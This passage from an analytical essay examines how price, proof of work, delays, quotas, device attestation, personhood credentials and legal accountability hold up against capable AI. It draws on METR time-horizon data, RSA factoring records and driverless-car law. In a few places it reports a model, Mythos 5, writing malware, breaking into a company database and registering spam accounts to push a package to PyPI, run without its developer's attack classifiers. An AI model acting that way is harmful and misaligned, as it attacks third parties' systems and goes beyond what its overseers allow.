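The need for a phone number stopped a model that could write malware and break into a company's database, though a person could have bought a number for a few dollars. The model lacked money, a barrier that fits none of the three kinds. A more skilled program might earn the money, but it would still have to pay the same price.

Paying often involves the other kinds of barrier. A card payment requires the card's details, which are a secret, and the card can be traced to an account holder whom a court can find. Cash and some prepaid cards mostly avoid both barriers, leaving only the price. A price alone stops people and programs alike when the action is worth less to them than it costs, so by the rule p × v > c it discourages bulk spam far more than a single valuable fraud.

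Gatekeepers can also require computing time. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed that a sender's computer complete a moderately hard calculation for each e-mail. The recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. Such schemes are now known as proof of work, and Bitcoin relies on one.

If each message took ten seconds of computation, one processor could send 8,640 a day. At a rental price of four cents an hour, each message would cost about $0.00011, eleven times the revenue per message in the old estimate for pharmaceutical spam. A spammer who rented processors would therefore lose money, but one who used other people's infected computers wouldn't pay for the processing. The same cost per attempt would be far too small to protect a bank account or a job vacancy.

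Proof of work is the opposite of a CAPTCHA, because machines do it far better than people. Like a public key, it works only while nobody knows a shortcut for the calculation. But passing it requires no secret and leaves nobody liable. It only requires spending money on electricity and equipment.

### Delays, quotas and bodies

*Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by the legal scholar Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle, groups proof of work with deliberate delays. Ohm and Frankle use the title phrase for systems that designers make wasteful on purpose, to protect something such as fairness or trust. One of their examples is IEX, a stock exchange that sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable. This delays orders by 350 microseconds, which is too short for a human trader to notice but is meant to take away the advantage of the fastest trading programs.

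Longer delays tend to favour software. A person on hold for an hour loses that hour, while a program can wait in a thousand queues at once with almost no loss. A waiting period that used to deter people with trivial requests may therefore deter only those without an agent to wait for them.

Delay is more useful when it supports another barrier. Ohm and Frankle mention the iPhone, which locks users out for longer after each mistyped passcode. If a phone allowed only one guess an hour, finding a random six-digit passcode would take 57 years on average. A delay can also give a gatekeeper time to check for problems. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, so a one-day wait before anyone could install new packages might have kept it from reaching the 15 systems. But honest programmers would also have to wait a day for every new package.

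Quotas, like the cap on grant applications, depend on knowing who is applying. If a new identity costs e and each identity can act m times, a quota adds

e ÷ m

to the cost of each action. The spammers on PyPI published about six projects per account. A limit of one would have forced them to create about 1,500 accounts, which at their fastest rate would have taken 29 hours. A quota on accounts that cost nothing therefore achieves little. One that counts passports is much stronger, but most of its strength comes from the passports.

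Gatekeepers also require people to turn up in person, as at an exam hall, a notary's office or a bank branch, which combines several barriers. The clerk can examine a physical document, and police can arrest a visitor who uses a false one. There is also a capability-gap barrier, because machines are bad at looking and behaving like a person in the same room. Even a perfect humanoid robot could be in only one place at a time. If an appointment takes half an hour, one body can attend 16 in an eight-hour day, so attending 10,000 in a day would take 625 bodies.

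| Barrier | What a perfectly skilled program still lacks | Does it reduce to the three kinds? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Money | No |
| Proof of work | Computing time | No, it is a form of price |
| Waiting period | Time | No |
| Quota | More identities | Yes, if a secret or an accountable person limits them |
| Bodily presence | A body in the room | Mostly, but each body also takes up time |

The three kinds do not cover every barrier. Prices and delays fit none of them, because they use up a scarce resource, such as money or time, regardless of who is acting or how skilled they are. A gatekeeper can adjust prices and delays, but they also burden the honest people who have the least to spend.

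A program's developer can also stop it. Anthropic had run Mythos 5 without the classifiers that screen its public models for cyberattacks, and later found that those classifiers would have blocked the attempt. A program stopped by its developer may have the skill, the secret and the money, but it lacks the developer's permission. PyPI can't rely on this protection, because it doesn't choose which models people use or whether their safeguards are switched on.

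### Checking the device instead of the person

A gatekeeper whose puzzle no longer works can stop testing skill and ask for evidence that is harder to fake. One option is device attestation, in which a phone or computer proves that it is a genuine product running approved software. The proof relies on a private key that the manufacturer built into a chip. In 2022, Apple gave its devices a version designed to protect privacy, which works in four steps.

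1. A website asks the browser for a token.
2. The device uses its built-in key to prove to Apple that it is genuine. Apple doesn't learn which website asked.
3. A separate issuer signs a token without seeing the part that would let it recognise the token later.
4. The browser passes the token to the website, which checks the signature with the issuer's public key.

The visitor does nothing, and the token shows the website only that some genuine device obtained it. This replaces a capability-gap barrier with a secret-based one, but the secret belongs to the device, so an agent running on its owner's phone passes as easily as the owner.

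For someone who wants tokens in bulk, attestation is mostly an added expense. Suppose a used phone costs $100 and the issuer allows it 100 tokens a day. Over a year, the phone can obtain 36,500 tokens at $2.74 per thousand, which is within the range that CAPTCHA-solving services charge. Attestation at these rates would spare honest visitors the nuisance of CAPTCHAs without making mass sign-ups much more expensive. A limit of one token a day would raise the price a hundredfold, but it would also prevent people from using two such websites on the same day.

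Attestation also gives manufacturers some control over who can use the web. A phone may fail attestation because it is old or because its owner has replaced the software. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a similar system for web browsers. Critics feared that websites would turn away browsers that the largest companies hadn't approved. Mozilla opposed the proposal, and Google dropped it later that year.

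The usual reply is that a website can offer visitors without a token another test, such as a puzzle. This lets in people with unusual devices, but an attacker who can solve the puzzle cheaply will still do that instead of using a phone.

### Proving that somebody is a person

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, confirm that someone is a real person and hasn't already enrolled, perhaps by seeing them face to face or checking an official document. The issuer would then give them a digital credential. Websites could ask visitors to prove they hold one, but wouldn't learn their names.

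Two properties define the scheme. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, so nobody can collect thousands. The credential also produces a different pseudonym for each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms, even by sharing their records. A website can still recognise a returning visitor and ban one who misbehaves, and that person can't simply come back under a new pseudonym.

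A credential therefore combines a check on presence or documents at enrolment with a secret at each use. It also sets a strict quota, so if PyPI had required a credential, the 207 accounts created in four hours would have needed 207 people. Mythos 5 could not have enrolled, though whoever runs a program can lend it a credential. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues accept that people will delegate to agents, and suggest that credentials could show that an agent is acting for a real person.

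A credential does not make its holder legally answerable, because the website's operator doesn't know whom to sue. The operator can at most exclude a pseudonym. That may be enough for a discussion forum, but a pharmacist or a court would still need a name.

People could also sell or rent their credentials. If one person in 1,000 did so in a country of 50 million, 50,000 credentials would be on the market. An attacker would have to pay for each one and would lose it after a ban, whereas e-mail addresses can be free.

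The main privacy objection is that enrolment creates a sensitive record, even if later use is anonymous. Several governments raised this objection to World, a project that scans people's irises to give each person one digital identity. Kenya suspended its enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data temporarily in 2024. The project's defenders reply that it can check for duplicates without keeping the images. But people still have to trust the scanner as well as the mathematics, and they can't change their irises if the data leaks.

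Websites may also demand credentials where they never needed to know whether a visitor was a person. Reading an article or searching for medical advice could then require enrolment. The pseudonyms would still hide people's names, but a government that controlled the only issuer could refuse an opponent a credential or cancel one already issued.

Other people would be excluded by accident. The World Bank estimates that hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and some who do have documents live far from an enrolment office or have reason to avoid one. Several issuers with different requirements would let more of these people in and stop any single issuer from controlling access. But the limit applies to each issuer separately, so if a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts. An attacker who needs a fake enrolment will also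 apply to whichever issuer checks least carefully.

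## How fast each kind gives way

The three kinds of barrier should give way at different rates, a prediction that dates and measurements can test. Capability-gap barriers should erode with each generation of models. Secret-based barriers should hold until somebody steals the secret or makes a mathematical advance. Accountability-based barriers should change when lawmakers, regulators or courts change the rules, or when people stop following them. These differences could explain why a government that issues personhood credentials expects to use the same scheme for decades, while a website that buys a new puzzle may need another within a year.

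Each pattern needs its own measure of speed.

| Kind of barrier | Expected pattern | What counts as a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-gap | Decline, with a fresh start at each replacement | How long machines take to manage tasks twice as long |
| Secret-based | Flat for years, then a sudden break | The chance of a break in any one year |
| Accountability-based | Steps | The delay between software doing a job and a rule saying who answers for it |

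The yearly chance that a barrier will break is hard to estimate if it has never broken. RSA dates from 1978, and nobody has published a way to factor long keys on an ordinary computer. But if the chance of such a discovery had been 6% every year, RSA would have had a one-in-20 chance of lasting 48 years. RSA's survival so far doesn't rule out a rate that high, and the rate may have risen since AI systems began to do original mathematics.

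### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

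The first five figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The sixth comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the last, which METR measured on a newer set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
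| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR calculated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure was about 3.6 months. At that pace, making a form ten times as long delays automation by about a year, while every honest applicant has to do ten times the work.

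Even that may be generous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily above 30 minutes. Many online forms take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could handle the short ones was already close to handling the long ones.

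The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

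METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from these tasks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

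Other figures from OpenAI suggest quicker progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in March agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, which implies that the length of task agents can handle doubled in under seven months on real work.

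The success rate an agent needs depends on who is using it. A low rate may be enough for bulk applications, but someone who wants one tax return filed correctly needs far more than 80%.

Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November update that added tasks calling for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

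A CAPTCHA can't create a lasting barrier by testing judgement, because its server must know the right answer and score millions of replies without human help. Developers can train a model on tasks that are scored automatically. An employer or a court can test judgement, but has to pay somebody to read the answers.

### Factored keys, from 512 bits to 896

A company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of large numbers in 1991 and offered prizes for factoring them. The list provides an unusually clear public record of how fast secret-based barriers give way. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that the numbers' names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits.

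| Challenge number | Length in bits | Date of factoring |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 |
| RSA-200 | 663 | May 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 |

*Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at LORIA, a French computer science laboratory, covers the entries from RSA-200 to RSA-250. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) dates RSA-260 to 3 September.

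The record rose by 384 bits over 27 years, or about 14 bits a year. At that pace, it would reach 1,024 bits around 2035 and 2,048 bits around 2107. Estimating from the work required gives a similar answer for 2,048 bits. Cook rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, and NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at 112. The 38-bit difference means about 275 billion times as much work. If computing costs halved every two years, offsetting that increase would take 76 years.

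The two records of September 2026 are close to the old trend, though they look sudden after a gap of more than six years. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* puts the effort for RSA-250 at 2,700 years of work by one processor core. Emmanuel Thomé, who was on that team, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much. If the next ten digits tripled the work again, RSA-896 took nine times the work of RSA-250. If the cost of computing had halved every two years since February 2020, the same money would have bought almost exactly that much more computing. Eric Lu, the engineer who factored RSA-260, has said little about the method, but the result didn't require new mathematics.

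A barrier based on a secret key erodes slowly and fairly predictably, and gatekeepers can stay ahead by choosing longer keys, but they haven't always done so. In the 1990s, American export rules limited much of the software sold abroad to 512-bit keys. Researchers factored a key of that length in 1999, and in 2015 another team did it in four hours on $75 of rented computers. That same year, security researchers found that many websites would still accept 512-bit keys if an attacker asked for them.

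Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' keys, stopped issuing 1024-bit certificates at the end of 2013, before anyone had publicly broken a key of that length. More than 12 years later, in September 2026, still nobody had publicly factored an ordinary 1024-bit number. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) had called 1024-bit keys the next hurdle after a team factored a 307-digit number in 11 months, though that number's special form made it much easier to factor than a real key of similar length. By contrast, 512-bit keys stayed in use for at least 16 years after they were broken.

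Most attackers never attempt the calculation needed to break a secret, so in practice theft determines how long most secrets last. Factoring RSA-250 would cost about $950,000 at four cents per core-hour, while criminals sell access to a company's network for around $700.

### Who answers for a car with no driver

Lawmakers wrote traffic law on the assumption that a car had a driver whom the police could fine. In November 2017 Waymo, a sister company of Google, began running cars near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened its driverless ride service to the public in October 2020. By then, some governments had decided who would be legally responsible for such a car, while others took years longer.

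| Place | Rule making an owner or company answerable | Delay after November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Law in force September 2017 | None, as it came two months earlier |
| Arizona | Governor's order, March 2018 | 4 months |
| Britain | *Automated Vehicles Act*, May 2024 | 6½ years |
| California | Law signed September 2024, notices from July 2026 | Nearly 7 years, and almost 9 until the first notices |

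The Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator when police enforce traffic rules, whether or not anybody is inside. Arizona's order let police cite whoever was testing or operating the car, including a company.

Britain's Act is more thorough. Before the government will authorise a self-driving vehicle, a company must vouch for how it drives, and the vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. While the system is in control, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but is still responsible for things like insurance. A company that hides safety information from the regulator commits a crime, and its senior managers can be personally liable. The government planned for the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027, after the necessary detailed regulations are made.

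California let companies charge for driverless rides in 2022 without changing its rules on tickets. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to cite. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can use these notices, which are not fines, when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit.

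The cars were equally capable on both sides of the Arizona border, so technology can't explain a difference of years. The rules kept the accountability-based barrier but moved responsibility from a driver to a company, and a car with no company responsible for it still can't legally carry passengers.

The change matters to the people involved. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the employee in the driver's seat later pleaded guilty to endangerment. If the government had authorised the car under Britain's Act, investigators would also have had a company that had formally vouched for its driving.

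An accountability-based barrier can return after it has been relaxed. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because the state concluded that Cruise had withheld video of the accident. Once machines can solve a puzzle, however, it stays solvable for them unless the gatekeeper changes it.

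### Cases that fit badly

Some puzzles stayed in use long after programs could solve them. A program beat a distorted-text CAPTCHA in 2003, but websites relied on distorted text for the next 11 years. In 2014, Google reported that its own software read the hardest versions with 99.8% accuracy. A puzzle keeps working as a barrier until solutions are cheap and easy to obtain, though bulk buyers could always hire human solvers cheaply.

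Time horizons don't predict which puzzles models will solve, either. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was over five hours, yet it solved only 5.9% of the Next-Gen puzzles, which take people 31 seconds each. On other tests, scores have jumped suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that people can work out without instructions. When it was released in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. METR's curve is smooth because it averages over many tasks, but any single task may go from nearly impossible to easy within one or two model generations. A gatekeeper who relies on one puzzle therefore gets less warning than the curve suggests.

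The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are a harder case for the claim that secrets hold until a mathematical advance defeats them. The findings are such an advance, but any barrier holds until something defeats it. The claim is informative only if mathematical advances arrive on a different schedule from improvements in AI, and in 2026 AI systems produced several of these advances, including the attack on HAWK and the discovery of weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

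These secrets still differ from puzzles in two ways. First, HAWK was a new design that nobody yet depended on, and the known losses for RSA were small. Second, strengthening the defence burdens users much less, because they hardly notice a longer key but do notice a harder puzzle. If new models keep finding weaknesses in public-key systems, though, those systems will start to need replacing every few years, as CAPTCHAs do. Replacing them would also take far longer, since a website can change its puzzle overnight but can't change the chip inside a customer's hardware token.

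Accountability-based barriers can also change faster than expected. Utah's agreement with Doctronic needed no vote in the legislature. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US Drug Enforcement Administration took only weeks to let doctors prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had never examined in person. It described the exception as temporary and has renewed it several times. Arizona's rule on driverless vehicles needed one signature, while Britain's needed a review by two law commissions, an Act of Parliament and then regulations. The number of people who must agree seems to predict the delay better than the difficulty of the subject does.

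Practice can change without anyone's agreement. The signer in the earlier example stops reading once the software makes fewer than one costly error in 375 documents. If the error rate started at 2% and halved every year, the signer would stop after about three years. The written rule would stay the same, so a record of laws alone would not show this slower weakening of the barrier.

### One cause behind all three

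As AI improves, signers stop reading what they sign. Better AI also writes e-mails that persuade people to hand over passwords, and it now finds weaknesses in cryptography. The rates at which the three kinds of barrier give way are therefore not independent, which matters to a gatekeeper who combines them in the hope that they won't all fail together.

Suppose each of three barriers has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in 1,000. Suppose instead that half of each barrier's risk comes from a single event, such as the release of a much stronger model, that defeats all of them. Each barrier still has a 10% chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail together rises to about one in 20. Adding a fourth barrier exposed to the same event would barely reduce that chance.

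The link can also work in the gatekeeper's favour. AI can filter phishing e-mails and find leaked keys before a thief does. If it cuts the cost of reviewing a document from $100 to $20, the signer above again saves money by reading each one, until the software makes fewer than one error in 1,875 documents. However, a criminal can adopt a new model on the day of its release, while a bank or hospital may need months to approve one.

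### How quickly institutions yield

That difference in speed is the subject of a wider dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They say many heads of AI companies instead believe superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine.

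Accountability-based barriers are bottlenecks of this sort, and evidence from driverless cars and office work partly supports Kapoor and colleagues' view. Waymo's cars were on the road for nearly nine years before an officer in California could send the company a notice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. An organisation has little reason to rewrite its rules for software that still needs supervision.

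Competition is the best reason to expect faster change. A gatekeeper who insists on a slow step may lose business to one who doesn't, and the rest then have to match the quickest. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to get a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them and mocked California for holding back innovation. Something similar may be starting in medicine. Soon after Utah began its trial, legislators in other states introduced bills to license AI services.

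Arizona's experience is also a reason for caution. The fatal crash in Tempe happened 15 months after the cars arrived, and the same governor suspended Uber's testing within days. Arizona's example also did not speed up approval in California much, since permission to drive in Phoenix is not valid in San Francisco.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota soon abolished its limit on interest rates, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. After Delaware passed a similar law in 1981, New York's limit no longer protected New Yorkers who borrowed from banks based in either state.

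The effect of competition therefore depends on whether other places have to honour a lenient gatekeeper's decision. Driving permits and medical licences are mostly valid only in the country that issues them, so each government can take its own time. An e-mail address from the least careful provider works on websites everywhere, as Claude Mythos 5's registration with PyPI showed. Company registration is also recognised widely, because most countries let a foreign company sign contracts and sue. If one country allowed AI systems to run companies with no human director, businesses elsewhere could soon be dealing with those companies, whatever their own legislators had decided.
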